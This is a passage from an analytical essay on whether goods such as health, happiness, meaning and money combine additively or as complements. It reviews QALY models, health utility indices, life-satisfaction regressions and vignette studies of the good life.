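Attema and colleagues suggest that their design may have caused the reversal, and they draw no firm conclusions about what people ought to prefer. They recommend describing outcomes as final states rather than changes when the aim is to guide decisions. A survey about futures would have the same problem. Whether people seemed to treat freedom and happiness as substitutes could depend on whether the survey described a future as adding freedom to a poor world or taking it away from a good one.

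Other evidence on money and health is divided too. Attema and colleagues list six studies in which extra money was worth more to people in better health and four in which it was worth less. Both results make sense, because a healthy person can enjoy travel more, while a sick person may need to pay for care. *New findings from the time trade-off for income approach* used trade-offs between income and years of life, and its estimates of how quickly worth rises with income differed between questions, which conflicts with the simplest multiplicative formula. But the pattern could also arise because later years count for less or because the curve for income has a different shape, so the paper rejects neither the multiplicative nor the additive form.

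### Quality times length

Health economists have studied one pair of goods, the quality and the length of life, for much longer. Their standard unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. Each state of health has a weight, with full health at 1 and death at 0, so ten years in a state with a weight of 0.5 count as 5 QALYs. To find the weight, researchers may use a time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in the state. If the answer is seven, the weight is 0.7. Researchers may also use a standard gamble, in which people say what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as living in the state for certain.

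More generally, the worth of t years in a state of health q is V(q) × W(t), where W is a curve that gives the worth of a length of life. The reason for multiplying is a short argument. Suppose that a person's choices among gambles over years of life do not depend on their state of health, as long as that state is fixed and better than death. Choices among gambles fix a scale of worth except for its zero and its unit, so a change in health can only shift the scale or stretch it. The worth of t years in state q must then be

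A(q) + V(q) × W(t)

where W(0) = 0. But living for zero years in any state of health is just immediate death, and *QALYs without bias* treats it that way, following work by John Miyamoto and colleagues. A(q) must therefore be the same for every q, and it disappears if death is worth 0. Only the product remains.

The argument rules out a sum, because under a sum good health would still add something to a life of no length. It doesn't require anyone to say how much length they would give up for quality. Length and quality multiply because the gambles are independent and because, almost as a matter of logic, health is irrelevant to someone with no time to live. No similar condition is obvious for happiness and freedom. Someone who thinks that happiness counts for nothing in a world without freedom accepts the equivalent condition, but the fragility thesis leaves open whether that is right.

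Joseph Pliskin, Donald Shepard and Milton Weinstein set out conditions for a formula of this kind in *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status* (1980). Besides independence, they required that a person would give up the same fraction of their remaining years for a cure, however many years they had. The result is a product raised to a power, (V(q) × t)^r. They also asked people to make hypothetical choices, but later researchers interpreted the answers differently. Andersen and colleagues cite them as support for indifference between the all-or-nothing and one-good gambles. Attema, L'Haridon and van de Kuilen cite them as evidence that people prefer a gamble between a long life without pain and a short life with pain to a gamble between a long life with pain and a short life without it. Miyamoto and Stephen Eraker tested the product in *A Multiplicative Model of the Utility of Survival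 Duration and Health Quality* (1988) by comparing choices over years of survival at different levels of health. The independence condition was fairly well supported.

We can tell which power is right from choices between gambles, but not from choices without risk. Attema, Frasch and L'Haridon (2020), in *Multivariate risk preferences in the QALY model*, ran the gamble test on 121 business students, with a base of 40 years at 60% of full health. In one question, the one-good gamble gave an even chance of 40 years at 40% or 20 years at 60%, which is 16 or 12 healthy years. The all-or-nothing gamble gave an even chance of 20 years at 40% or 40 years at 60%, which is 8 or 24 healthy years. The all-or-nothing gamble has the higher average, 16 against 14, but its worse outcome is 8 healthy years rather than 12. Someone who valued the logarithm of healthy years would be indifferent, since 16 × 12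 = 8 × 24.

The students chose the all-or-nothing gamble about 90% of the time, and only five chose the one-good gamble more often than not. They made the cautious choice 66% of the time when only quality was at stake and 74% of the time when only length was. Caution usually favours the one-good gamble, so their preference for the all-or-nothing gamble is good evidence that they treated quality and length as complements.

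The same students faced choices that test the product in more detail. If V and W both flatten out as they rise, as caution about each good suggests, a risk to quality does more harm in a long life because the person lives with the result for longer. About 73% of choices put such a risk in the shorter life. Similarly, a risk to length does more harm when quality is high, and 63% of choices put that risk in the life of lower quality. If people valued length and quality additively, they would be indifferent in both cases.

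Another task tested independence by asking the students to choose how intensively to treat a disease that left them at 60% of full health. Full treatment had an even chance of raising that to 100% or lowering it to 50%. If the product formula is right, their choice should not depend on life expectancy. On average they chose an intensity of 64% with 20 years to live, 63% with 30 and 62% with 40. But only 41% gave the same answer when asked again, so the task could easily have missed a real difference.

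The students were about 20 years old, had little experience of illness and were choosing between imaginary lives. Still, 90% is striking, particularly because correlation aversion is the usual finding for other pairs of goods. For that finding, Attema and colleagues cite *Experiments on bivariate risk preferences* (Ebert and van de Kuilen, 2015), which paired a person's own wealth with waiting time and with someone else's wealth. The results probably differ because quality is a feature of the years themselves, and more years mean more time to enjoy it. Among the goods in the fragility debate, novelty is the closest parallel, because it too affects what each further hour is worth. Knowledge and beauty are less like quality in this respect.

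### Where the product breaks down

The product formula fails for some people at the extremes. It implies that extra years in a given state of health are either always good or always bad. But Sutherland and colleagues found in 1982 that people may want to live in a poor state of health only up to a certain length of time, called the maximal endurable time, and see any further years as a harm. Past that point, they consider a longer life better in good health but worse in poor health. This is a crossover interaction, which no rescaling of worth can remove.

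The product formula fails in a different way when little life remains. In *Speech and Survival* (1981), Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked healthy volunteers how much life expectancy they would give up to keep their voices if they had cancer of the larynx. When the remaining life was short, they were unwilling to give up any. If value is linear in years, the product formula implies that they should give up the same fraction of a short life as of a long one. Some people refuse trades more generally. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick* reports that people who more strongly value prolonging life give up fewer years in time trade-offs, and that those who want to stay alive no matter what are reluctant to give up any.

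Maximal endurable time suggests that quality is essential, since no number of extra years makes up for a bad enough state. McNeil's volunteers, in contrast, acted as though no improvement in quality could replace time when time was short. In both cases, people's willingness to trade at ordinary levels was a poor predictor of their choices when quality or time was very low. But some refusals to trade time for quality may reflect a general dislike of giving up life in an interview rather than a settled judgment about quality. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick* explains these refusals partly by people's attitudes towards death.

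### The first flaw costs most

Health itself has several parts, and questionnaires that combine them into a single number have to assume or estimate how they interact. The Health Utilities Index Mark 3 (HUI3) covers vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, thinking and pain. David Feeny and colleagues published its formula in *Multiattribute and Single-Attribute Utility Functions for the Health Utilities Index Mark 3 System* (2002):

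u = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

Each b is 1 when that part of health is normal and lower when it is impaired. Full health is worth 1 and death 0. The numbers came from interviews with a random sample of people in Hamilton, Ontario, who rated states of health and answered standard gambles. The formula predicted the directly measured worth of 73 states well, with a correlation of 0.88.

If one part of health falls to b = 0.7, u falls from 1 to 0.59, a loss of 0.41. If a second part also falls to 0.7, u falls to 0.30, a further loss of 0.29. The interaction is 1 + 0.30 − 0.59 − 0.59 = +0.12, so the parts of health are complements. Subtracting 0.371 shifts every value of u equally, so it doesn't affect the sign of the interaction. A person with these values would prefer an even chance of both losses or neither, worth 0.65 on average, to a certain loss in one part, worth 0.59.

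The EQ-5D, a shorter questionnaire, asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, each with three levels in the original version. In *Modeling Valuations for EuroQol Health States* (1997), Paul Dolan estimated values for all 243 combinations from time trade-offs made by about 3,000 members of the British public. His formula subtracts an amount for each problem, plus a one-time deduction of 0.081 if there is any problem and another of 0.269 if any problem is at the worst level. Extreme pain alone therefore lowers the value by 0.74 and confinement to bed alone lowers it by 0.66, but confinement to bed lowers it by only 0.31 for someone already in extreme pain. The interaction is +0.35, the sum of the two one-time deductions.

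In the American values that Shaw, Johnson and Coons published in 2005, problems after the first also lower the value of a person's health by less than they would alone. But in the values for England that Devlin and colleagues (2018) produced with a five-level version of the questionnaire, the losses are additive. Positive interactions are common in health indices, but whether one appears depends partly on the method.

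Dolan's treatment of states worse than death shows how. To value such a state, interviewers asked how many years of full health at the end of a ten-year life would make up for the years in the bad state before it. If the answer is 3⅓, each bad year cancels half a good one, which suggests a worth of −0.5. Because this calculation can give very large negative numbers, Dolan divided the years of full health by ten and recorded −0.33. Suppose each of two flaws alone leaves a worth of 0.3. If the two together are worth −0.5, the interaction is −0.1, but if they are worth −0.33, it is +0.07. Limiting the negative values in this way makes the second flaw look less harmful and can change the result from substitutes to complements.

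Another limitation is that the HUI3 formula uses a single interaction for every pair of problems, so all eight parts of health have to interact in the same direction. It implies that going blind lowers a hearing person's score by 0.53 and a deaf person's by 0.33. That is hard to believe, because a deaf person relies on sight to follow a conversation. Sight and hearing are substitutes at least for communication, even if other parts of health are complements. Any survey that fitted one σ to all human values would have the same limitation.

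### Losses and cures

The health indices mostly treat goods as complements, whereas people choosing between gambles over gains of money and years treated them as substitutes. The difference may arise because the indices count down from full health and so measure losses. When participants in Attema and colleagues' experiment with money and years faced losses, they too acted as though the goods were complements. Diminishing sensitivity to losses could explain both the indices and the choices over losses. So could averaging, if one bad part of a description weighs heavily in the overall judgment and a second adds little.

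Researchers could separate these explanations from true complementarity by asking people to value cures for someone who has both flaws. In the HUI3 example, complementarity implies that the first cure should be worth 0.29 and the second 0.41, because restoring one part of health makes the other more valuable. If people instead respond to changes, and each further change matters less to them, they will value the first cure more than the second. The health states are the same in either direction, so a difference between the answers would show that the starting point affects people's judgments.

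### Missing faculties

The gambles over money and years all involved modest changes, and even the gambles over quality of life never went below 10% of full health. The HUI3 comes closer to the absence of a good, because the worst level of several parts of health is the complete loss of a faculty. The values below use Feeny and colleagues' weights, and the last column assumes that worth is proportional to years, as in the simplest QALY calculation.

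| State, otherwise healthy | Product of the b values | Worth of a year | Years that match 10 in full health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to speak intelligibly | 0.68 | 0.56 | 18 |
| Blind | 0.61 | 0.47 | 21 |
| Unable to walk at all | 0.58 | 0.42 | 24 |
| Unable to remember or think | 0.42 | 0.20 | 49 |
| Blind and deaf | 0.37 | 0.14 | 72 |
| Worst levels of both thinking and emotion | 0.19 | −0.11 | No number |

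Losing any one faculty completely leaves a life with positive worth, so enough extra years would make up for the loss. Although the formula is multiplicative, no single part of health is essential, because none of the b values falls to zero. Blindness removes about half of the worth of a year, which is severe but far from the near-total loss in the fragility thesis. Two losses together can push the worth of a year below zero, and then extra years cannot make up for them.

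The numbers are least reliable at the extremes. The worst level of emotion describes someone so unhappy that life is not worth living, but the formula values a year in that state at 0.26. Either the people interviewed did not take the description literally, or the formula fits extreme states badly. The interviewees were also mostly imagining these conditions rather than living with them.

The index also cannot show whether more of one part of health would make up for the loss of another, because each part stops at normal. It cannot test, for example, whether hearing ten times better than normal would make up for blindness. Extra years of life are the only compensation available, and the figures in the last column were calculated by multiplying. Feeny and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose between 10 years with sight and 21 without it.

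## Satisfaction with parts of life and with life as a whole

Satisfaction surveys, unlike most of the interviews behind the health indices, ask people about the lives they are actually living. Each respondent rates several parts of life, which researchers call domains, such as work, health, family and money, and also rates life as a whole. The researcher then runs a regression, which finds the formula that best predicts the overall rating from the domain ratings. The usual formula is additive:

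S = c + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ

Here S is satisfaction with life as a whole, c is a constant and the d's are the domain ratings. Each b shows how much higher S tends to be when a person rates that domain one point higher and the other domains the same. To test whether two domains are complements, the researcher adds the term b₁₂ × d₁ × d₂ to the formula. The domains look like complements if b₁₂ is positive and like substitutes if it is negative. Respondents never face a trade-off, so the researcher infers how domains combine from differences between people, who also differ in many other ways.

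Additive formulas predict overall life satisfaction fairly well from people's satisfaction with parts of their lives. In *Individual Importance Weighting of Domain Satisfaction Ratings does Not Increase Validity* (Rohrer and Schmukle, 2018), 5,049 American adults rated their satisfaction with ten domains from 0 to 4. They also rated five statements about their lives as a whole, such as "In most ways, my life is close to my ideal", from 1 to 5. The domain ratings explained about half of the variation in overall satisfaction. With the other domains equal, an extra point for money went with 0.18 more points of overall satisfaction, and an extra point for family with 0.17. The figure was 0.08 for both health and work, and 0.03 for friends. Money also had the largest weight among 530 Chilean workers, followed by family.

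### Importance times satisfaction

Most of the "multiplicative" models in this field have nothing to do with whether domains are complements. They multiply a person's satisfaction with a domain by the importance the person gives to it, and then add up the results:

S = i₁d₁ + i₂d₂ + … + iₙdₙ

If someone gives work an importance of 3, an extra point of satisfaction with work always adds 3, whatever is happening in the family. The interaction between work and family is zero, so the valuation is additive in the sense that matters for fragile values. The models test whether domain weights differ between people.

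Weighting satisfaction with each part of life by its importance has done badly in tests, though the idea sounds obviously right. Angus Campbell, Philip Converse and Willard Rodgers found no benefit from importance weights in their 1976 book *The Quality of American Life*. In a 1984 comparison that corrected for some people's tendency to agree with any statement, importance times satisfaction predicted overall job satisfaction better than additive formulas did, but it failed again for life as a whole. Many later studies had fewer than 200 participants.

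Rohrer and Schmukle had a much larger sample and tried several versions. The last three rows of the table give results from cross-validation, in which researchers fit a formula to nine-tenths of the sample and test how well it predicts the rest.

| Formula for predicting life satisfaction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Equal weights for all ten domains | 48.37% |
| Each person's own importance ratings as weights | 48.86% |
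| The average person's importance ratings as weights | 48.74% |
| Weights that fit the data best, the same for everyone | 51.15% |
| The same, plus importance ratings | 51.22% |
| The same, plus importance times satisfaction | 51.23% |

Giving money more weight than hobbies helps predict overall life satisfaction, but knowing how important money is to a particular person adds almost nothing. This is partly because people rate nearly everything as important. About 72% called a good family life extremely important, and fewer than 1% chose either of the two lowest answers. Weights that vary so little can't change much, and scores with and without individual weights correlated at 0.993.

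When Rohrer and Schmukle studied one domain at a time, importance seemed to matter more. An extra point of job satisfaction went with 0.37 more points of life satisfaction for someone who gave work average importance, and 0.42 for someone who rated it one point more important. But the importance of work also strengthened the link between satisfaction with hobbies and life satisfaction to a similar degree, which should not happen if people weight each domain by its own importance. Only religious faith, the domain whose importance people disagreed about most, clearly showed the expected pattern.

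Tiefenbach and Kohlbacher (2015), in *Individual differences in the relationship between domain satisfaction and happiness*, found more mixed results in a national sample from Japan. Satisfaction with some domains was related to happiness only among people who considered the domain important, while for other domains importance made no difference. Rohrer and Schmukle object that the analysis also included satisfaction with one's purpose in life, which is closer to a measure of overall wellbeing than to a domain and may have hidden the effects of the other domains.

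### Formulas that let domains interact

The economist Mariano Rojas asked the more relevant question of how easily satisfaction in one domain makes up for dissatisfaction in another. His data came from a 2001 survey in central Mexico, in which about 1,540 people rated their happiness on a seven-point scale (Rojas 2004, *Well-being and the Complexity of Poverty*). In 2006 he compared four formulas for combining the domains: an additive one, a semi-logarithmic one that adds the logarithm of each domain's level, a double logarithmic one that multiplies the levels, and the CES formula.

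The additive formula fitted about as well as the others, but Rojas preferred the CES formula for understanding satisfaction because the additive one assumes in advance how easily satisfaction in one domain can replace satisfaction in another.

The four formulas differ on whether other domains can make up for a missing one, but they fit the data almost equally well. Adding and multiplying give similar results at ordinary levels of satisfaction. If someone rates two domains 5 and 7 out of 10, the average is 6 and the square root of the product is 5.9. For ratings of 2 and 10, the results are 6 and 4.5, so only data from people with very uneven ratings can show which formula is better.

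Few people are completely satisfied with their friendships but not at all satisfied with their family life. In the American survey, 1.7% of respondents, about 88 people, were not at all satisfied with their family life. About 24% of all respondents were completely satisfied with their friendships, so if the two ratings were unrelated, roughly 21 people would have given both answers. The real number is probably much smaller, because the two ratings had a correlation of 0.57, the joint highest of any pair of domains.

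Suppose that life satisfaction really were the product of two domains, each with an average of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 1, which is close to the American figures. If x and y are a person's distances from the two averages, the product is

(2.7 + x)(2.7 + y) = 7.29 + 2.7x + 2.7y + xy

If x and y are independent, the terms 2.7x and 2.7y together contribute 14.6 to the variance, and xy contributes 1. So an additive formula would capture about 94% of the variation that the two domains produce, even though the true relationship is purely multiplicative. Measurement error makes the remaining 6% harder to detect. If 70% of the variance in each rating is genuine, only about half of the variance in their product is genuine, since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

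Detecting weaker interactions takes large samples. If the domains explain half of the variation in life satisfaction and an interaction explains another 0.3%, a study needs about 1,300 people for an 80% chance of detecting it. Rojas's measure combining all seven domains covers only 579 of his respondents, according to the World Database of Happiness' *Correlational findings*.

### Catalan adolescents and the top of the scale

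*Using non-linear models for a complexity approach to psychological well-being*, a study of 968 adolescents by researchers in Catalonia, found that a formula with interactions between eight dimensions of wellbeing explained more than a linear one. But eight dimensions produce 28 products and eight squares, and adding these 36 terms to a linear formula never worsens its fit to the same data. In the American survey, adding the product of importance and satisfaction explained another 0.26% of the variation within the sample, but only 0.01% in cross-validation.

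A larger set of answers, from 4,670 Catalan pupils aged 11 to 17, is more informative, partly because of a problem at the top of the scale. Many pupils rated their life 10 out of 10, and some might have gone higher. Suppose someone doing badly in two domains would rate their life 7, and doing well in either domain adds 2. Doing well in both should give 11, but the highest possible answer is 10. The interaction is then 10 + 7 − 9 − 9 = −1, so the domains look like substitutes even though their effects simply add.

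When the researchers took the answers at face value, they found a significant negative interaction, but it disappeared when they treated a 10 as meaning "10 or more". That left only one interaction, a positive one between knowledge and leisure on one side and health, standard of living and achievements on the other. It was small, with a standardized coefficient of 0.05, compared with 0.27 and 0.31 for the two groups of domains. The formula with separate interactions fitted best either way, even after a penalty for its extra terms. The additive formula fitted worse than the CES formula when answers were taken at face value, but better when a 10 could mean more than 10.

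The correction assumes that satisfaction has no upper limit. Some researchers think there is one, because the nervous system can respond only so much to any stimulation. If a person who answers 10 cannot be more satisfied, then the negative interaction is real, and domains become substitutes near the top of the scale. Either way, the finding concerns teenagers whose lives were mostly going well, so it is weak evidence about what happens when one domain collapses.

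### Needs, balance and the worst domain

Some psychologists study needs rather than domains, and needs are closer to goods like freedom and knowledge. Louis Tay and Ed Diener, in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), used polls from 123 countries covering food and shelter, safety, close relationships, respect, mastery and autonomy. They found that the link between meeting any one need and wellbeing was largely independent of whether the person's other needs were met. People who lacked basic necessities still seemed to benefit from friends and from control over their lives. This suggests an additive valuation, and it counts against the idea that some needs must be met before others matter at all.

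Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *It's Not Just the Amount That Counts* (2006). They measured how well people's needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness were satisfied. Among people with the same total, those whose satisfaction was spread evenly across the three needs reported higher wellbeing than those with a lot of one and little of another. If a point of autonomy could fully replace a point of relatedness, the spread shouldn't matter.

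The results are compatible, because diminishing returns within each need can produce a preference for balance without any interaction between needs. Suppose each of two needs adds the square root of its level to satisfaction, whatever the level of the other. Levels of 1 and 9 then give √1 + √9 = 4, while two levels of 5 give about 4.5.

German data raise the same ambiguity. *The More Negative the More Impact* used a nationally representative panel that interviews the same people year after year. People's satisfaction with a part of life was more closely related to their satisfaction with life as a whole the lower it was compared with their other ratings or with their own earlier rating of that part. A valuation that gives great weight to the scarcest good would produce this pattern, but so would an additive valuation with diminishing returns or a habit of dwelling on bad news. To separate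 complementarity from the other two explanations, researchers would have to check whether satisfaction with family makes less difference to overall satisfaction among people who are equally dissatisfied with their health than among people satisfied with it.

Diener, Richard Lucas, Shigehiro Oishi and Eunkook Suh reported in *Looking Up and Looking Down* (2002) that happy people give more weight to their best domains when they judge their lives, while unhappy people give more weight to their worst. If so, a single σ for everyone would be wrong, and the same person might treat domains almost as perfect substitutes in good times and as complements in bad ones. This difference in weighting could also be part of what makes people happy or unhappy, rather than a reflection of what they think a good life contains.

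### Does the whole colour the parts?

All these analyses assume that people build their overall judgment from the domains, which psychologists call the bottom-up model. In the top-down model, general contentment leads people to rate their job, home and health more highly. A regression would still find that domain ratings predict life satisfaction, but its coefficients would not show how much weight people give each domain. If contentment explained the whole relationship, we could learn nothing from the surveys about how goods combine.

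Daniel Heller, David Watson and Remus Ilies compared the two models in 2004 and preferred the top-down one because it was simpler, although the bottom-up model fitted better. Replication Index's *Comparing Top-Down and Bottom-Up Models of Subjective Well-Being*, a blog reanalysis using samples of 29,418 and 4,390 people, disputes that choice. Some people tend to describe everything about themselves favourably. The reanalysis estimates this "halo" from the correlations between people's ratings of their own personality traits, which are otherwise nearly independent, and removes it from their satisfaction ratings. In the larger sample, the bottom-up model scored 0.988 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit, and the top-down model scored 0.947. Satisfaction with health, work, income, housing and leisure together explained 56% of the variation in life satisfaction.

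This is reasonable evidence that domains matter in their own right. But the halo comes from the same people's self-reports, and ratings by friends or relatives would be a better check. The reanalysis also compares only additive models. Personality still affected satisfaction with the domains, since more anxious and moody people in the larger sample tended to be less satisfied with all five.

The halo makes interactions harder to study. It moves all of a person's ratings up or down together, so fewer people report one excellent domain and one terrible one. It also pushes cheerful people's ratings towards the top of the scale, where the ceiling can make domains look like substitutes.

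### An excellent life with one severe problem

These surveys allow a partial test of Moorhouse and MacAskill's remark that chronic pain may leave an otherwise excellent life closer to the median than to the top. Rohrer and Schmukle's additive formula predicts that a person completely satisfied with all ten domains will score about 1.08 points above average on the five-point scale. The table shows how much of that lead would remain if satisfaction with one domain fell from 4 to 0 and the others stayed at 4.

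| Domain at zero | Share of the lead that remains |
|---|---|
| Money | 33% |
| Family | 37% |
| Marriage or relationship | 59% |
| Housing | 67% |
| Health | 70% |
| Work | 70% |
| Friends | 89% |

Below 50%, the person is closer to the average than to the top. So the remark is true for money and family but not for health, the domain closest to chronic pain.

The formula probably understates the damage from poor health, though, because it counts every point of satisfaction equally. If each point matters more at the bottom of the scale, as in Germany, the fall in health satisfaction from 4 to 0 lowers life satisfaction by more than the average slope suggests. The effect would have to be about 1.7 times as large to bring the person halfway to the average, which is quite possible. The formula also holds the other domains at 4, although severe pain makes it harder to work, earn money and enjoy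 hobbies. If satisfaction with each of those three also fell by two points, only 18% of the lead would remain.

The exact figures depend on small coefficients and on extrapolating to lives that few respondents lead. But they show that an additive formula can reproduce the remark when a problem in one domain causes problems in others.

A life near the median is also far from being nearly worthless. In the Mexican survey, fewer than 5% of people said they were not happy. If one severe problem cancelled most of a fortunate person's advantage, it would still be far from cancelling nearly everything good about their life.

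### People who lack a domain altogether

People who lack an essential good could reveal the most about it, but they often drop out of the analysis. The American survey let respondents answer that their job, relationship or faith did not apply to them. Rohrer and Schmukle's main analysis excluded anyone who left a domain unrated, which reduced the sample from 8,341 to 5,049. Using only the seven domains that apply to almost everyone increased the sample to 7,439, so job, relationship and faith account for most of the exclusions. Although the survey includes many people without a partner or a job, the main regression compares only people who have both.

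Including people without a partner would create another difficulty, because being single is not the same as being very dissatisfied with a partner. Some single people are content, and others badly want a relationship. A zero on a satisfaction scale measures how someone feels about a domain, not how much of the good they have. Someone may have a great deal of freedom and be dissatisfied with it, or have very little and never think about it.

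Adaptation makes this worse. Among the poorest fifth of households in Rojas's survey, 80% of people said they were happy or very happy, compared with 94% in the richest fifth. One explanation is that family and friends make up for a lack of money. Another is that people who have been poor for a long time expect less. In that case, poverty may still be bad for them in ways their answers do not show, and adaptation would look like easy substitution in the regression.

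Rojas also asked people what they meant by happiness and gave them eight phrases to choose from. About a quarter chose being satisfied with what they have and what they are, and accepting things as they are was another common answer. Someone who thinks of happiness as acceptance may report a happy life after losing a good they consider irreplaceable.

What people say they value can also differ from what predicts their satisfaction. Half of the American respondents called strong religious faith extremely important, but satisfaction with their faith did not help predict life satisfaction once their satisfaction with the other domains was known. A believer would not conclude from this that faith is worthless. The fragility thesis is about what makes a future good, while respondents can only report how satisfied they are with the life they have. To find out what people judge to be good, researchers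 have to ask them to evaluate lives directly, including lives that are not their own.

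## Ratings of described lives

In a vignette study, respondents read about an imaginary person and rate how good, desirable or meaningful that person's life is. The researcher chooses which goods the person has and randomly assigns the descriptions to respondents. Satisfaction surveys reach few people whose lives are excellent in one way and terrible in another, but a vignette study can include as many such lives as the researcher wants. Random assignment also avoids the halo problem in those surveys, because cheerful and gloomy respondents are equally likely to read about any given life.

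### Happiness, meaning and money

King and Scollon (1998), in *What Makes a Life Good?* (also cited as King and Napa, because Scollon then published as Napa), gave each respondent a "career survey" that a stranger had supposedly filled in, rating statements about work from 1, "completely false of me", to 5, "completely true of me". Happy strangers rated a statement about enjoying going to work 5 and one about hassles 1. Strangers with meaningful jobs rated a statement about touching people's lives 5 and one about leaving a legacy 4. Family income was either $31,000–40,000 or over $100,000.

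Each respondent saw one of eight versions, which varied the three goods. The respondents, 104 students and 264 other adults, rated how much they would like to have the person's life, how far it was "the good life", and its quality. They also judged the person's character, including whether he or she would go to heaven or hell.

Happiness and meaning affected the ratings far more than money did. *Money, Materialism, and the Good Life*, a later review by the same research group, reports effect sizes on the students' desirability ratings of 0.45 for happiness, 0.50 for meaning and 0.01 for income. The other adults rated richer lives as somewhat more desirable. The 1998 paper calls happiness and meaning "essential to the folk concept of the good life", but it uses the word for goods that strongly affect the ratings, and such goods can still be replaceable.

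The students most wanted the life that was both happy and meaningful. An additive valuation would also put that life first, so the ranking doesn't show whether the two goods are complements. Income did not interact with happiness or meaning in the students' desirability ratings, but with about 13 students per version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate interaction.

*Is the good life the easy life?* (Scollon and King, 2004) reports three larger follow-ups. The first, with 381 adults from workplaces and airports, found no significant interaction between happiness and meaning. The second, with about 365 students and other adults, found a significant interaction for how much people wanted the life. The third, with 275 people waiting for jury duty in Dallas, found a significant interaction for almost every question. Scollon and King describe the jurors' preference for having both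 goods as "overwhelming". These results suggest that happiness and meaning are complements, but the evidence is not very firm because the interaction appeared in only two of the three experiments.

Jean Twenge and Laura King (2005) used the same method for fulfilment in relationships and at work. Fulfilling relationships affected how desirable the life seemed more than fulfilling work did. Respondents also thought people with fulfilling relationships were more likely to go to heaven, while fulfilling work made no difference. The sizes of the two effects don't determine how relationships and work interact. Suppose that relationships raise ratings by 3 points on average and work by 1. Ratings of 8 for both, 7 for relationships alone, 5 for work alone and 4 for neither would give these averages, and the effects would be exactly additive. But ratings of 8.5, 6.5, 4.5 and 4.5 would give the same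 averages, and then work would add two points to a life with good relationships and nothing to a life without them.

### Does one good rescue a life that lacks the other?

The jurors' ratings of happiness and hard work show how one-sided a rescue can be. Some strangers had jobs that took a lot of effort and attention, and others had jobs that took little. The numbers below are apparently totals of the three desirability answers, and can range from 3 to 20.

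| | Hard work | Easy work |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 11.83 | 8.88 |
| Unhappy | 7.59 | 6.92 |

Happiness and hard work look like complements. The happy, hardworking life is rated 11.83, but it would score 9.55 if the two gains added, so the interaction is 11.83 + 6.92 − 8.88 − 7.59 = +2.28. Going from neither good to both raises the rating by 4.91 points. Happiness raises the rating of an idle life by 40% of that amount, while hard work raises the rating of an unhappy life by only 14% of it.

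A different spacing of the scale could in principle remove this interaction, but each point between 6.92 and 7.59 would have to be worth about 4.4 times as much as each point between 8.88 and 11.83. The bigger doubt is that effort may have made the happy life more attractive by suggesting more happiness, since the jurors thought the happy, hardworking person was the happiest of the four. Scollon and King speculate that this life sounded like the most fun. They also found that people assumed happiness when they read about meaning: the jurors put meaningful lives at 3.09 on a five-point scale of happiness and meaningless ones at 2.28. Happy lives in turn seemed more meaningful than unhappy ones. When meaning makes an unhappy life more attractive in such an experiment, part of the effect may come from happiness that the reader has assumed.

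Money and meaning looked more like substitutes. In the experiment with 381 adults, Scollon and King used three incomes: under $10,000, $31,000–40,000 and over $200,000. Meaning made the most difference to ratings of poor people's lives. A poor but meaningful life was rated about as close to "the good life" as a richer one. Wealth also made up for some of the lack of meaning, but less well than meaning made up for a lack of money. The interaction between money and meaning appeared for only one of the three desirability questions, and the person's happiness did not significantly change it.

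Judgments of the person's character depended more heavily on meaning. In the 1998 experiment, students thought almost as well of an unhappy person with a meaningful life and a modest income as of someone who also had happiness and a high income. If the life lacked meaning, neither happiness nor a high income made much difference to how good the person seemed. Meaning is the closest these experiments come to a good that nothing else can replace. But the students were judging virtue, so it is not surprising that income mattered little.

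The pattern can also depend on who does the rating. Scollon and King found that students preferred a meaningful job that took hard work to one that was easy, while other adults preferred the easy one. When the job was meaningless, the adults preferred hard work, by 4.19 to 3.35, and the students did not. No rescaling of the ratings can make the two groups agree, because they rank the lives in different orders. The adults had families and other commitments, and one of the statements about effort mentioned being exhausted at the end of the day, so they may have judged effort by how much it would take away from the rest of the person's life.

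### Wolf's two conditions for meaning

The philosopher Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that a life gets its meaning from loving things that are worthy of love and engaging with them. On her account, people who are fulfilled by something pointless don't have meaningful lives, and neither do people whose valuable work doesn't fulfil them. In the terms of the fragility debate, fulfilment and objective worth are both essential goods for meaning, but not for the value of a life as a whole.

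Wolf's method gives weight to what ordinary people say about meaning, so it matters to her theory whether they agree with it. If they do, their ratings of the four possible lives should look like 9, 1, 1 and 1, with a high score only for the life that has both goods. If they give credit for each good separately, the ratings should look more like 9, 5, 5 and 1, which no rescaling can turn into the first pattern.

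Michael Prinzing, Julian De Freitas and Barbara Fredrickson ran six experiments of this kind with 2,539 people. Feelings of interest, engagement and fulfilment made a life seem more meaningful, and so, independently, did its effects on other people. Respondents rated a life as more meaningful even when the fulfilment came from a senseless activity, such as copying out the dictionary by hand. This is hard to reconcile with Wolf's theory as a description of what ordinary people think, because on her account enjoying an activity that achieves nothing of value should not make a life more meaningful.

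Average ratings can be additive even if no respondent adds the two goods, though. Suppose half of the respondents care only about fulfilment and half only about worth, and each rates a life 9 if it has the good they care about and 1 if it doesn't. The averages will be 9 for the life with both goods, 5 for each life with one and 1 for the life with neither, the same as if everyone had added. To rule this out, researchers would have to show each respondent all four lives and analyze each person's answers separately.

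Joffrey Fuhrer and Florian Cova also started from Wolf's theory. Their respondents saw more meaning in the lives of people who were successful, competent and engaged in valuable and important goals. This supports the idea that objective worth counts toward meaning, but doesn't show that meaning requires it. In a second experiment, they took up an objection to Wolf from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen and found that judgments of meaning also depend on the order of events in a life and whether they form a coherent whole. Two lives with the same amount of each good can therefore differ in meaning, so a formula based only on those amounts will be incomplete, whether it adds or multiplies them.

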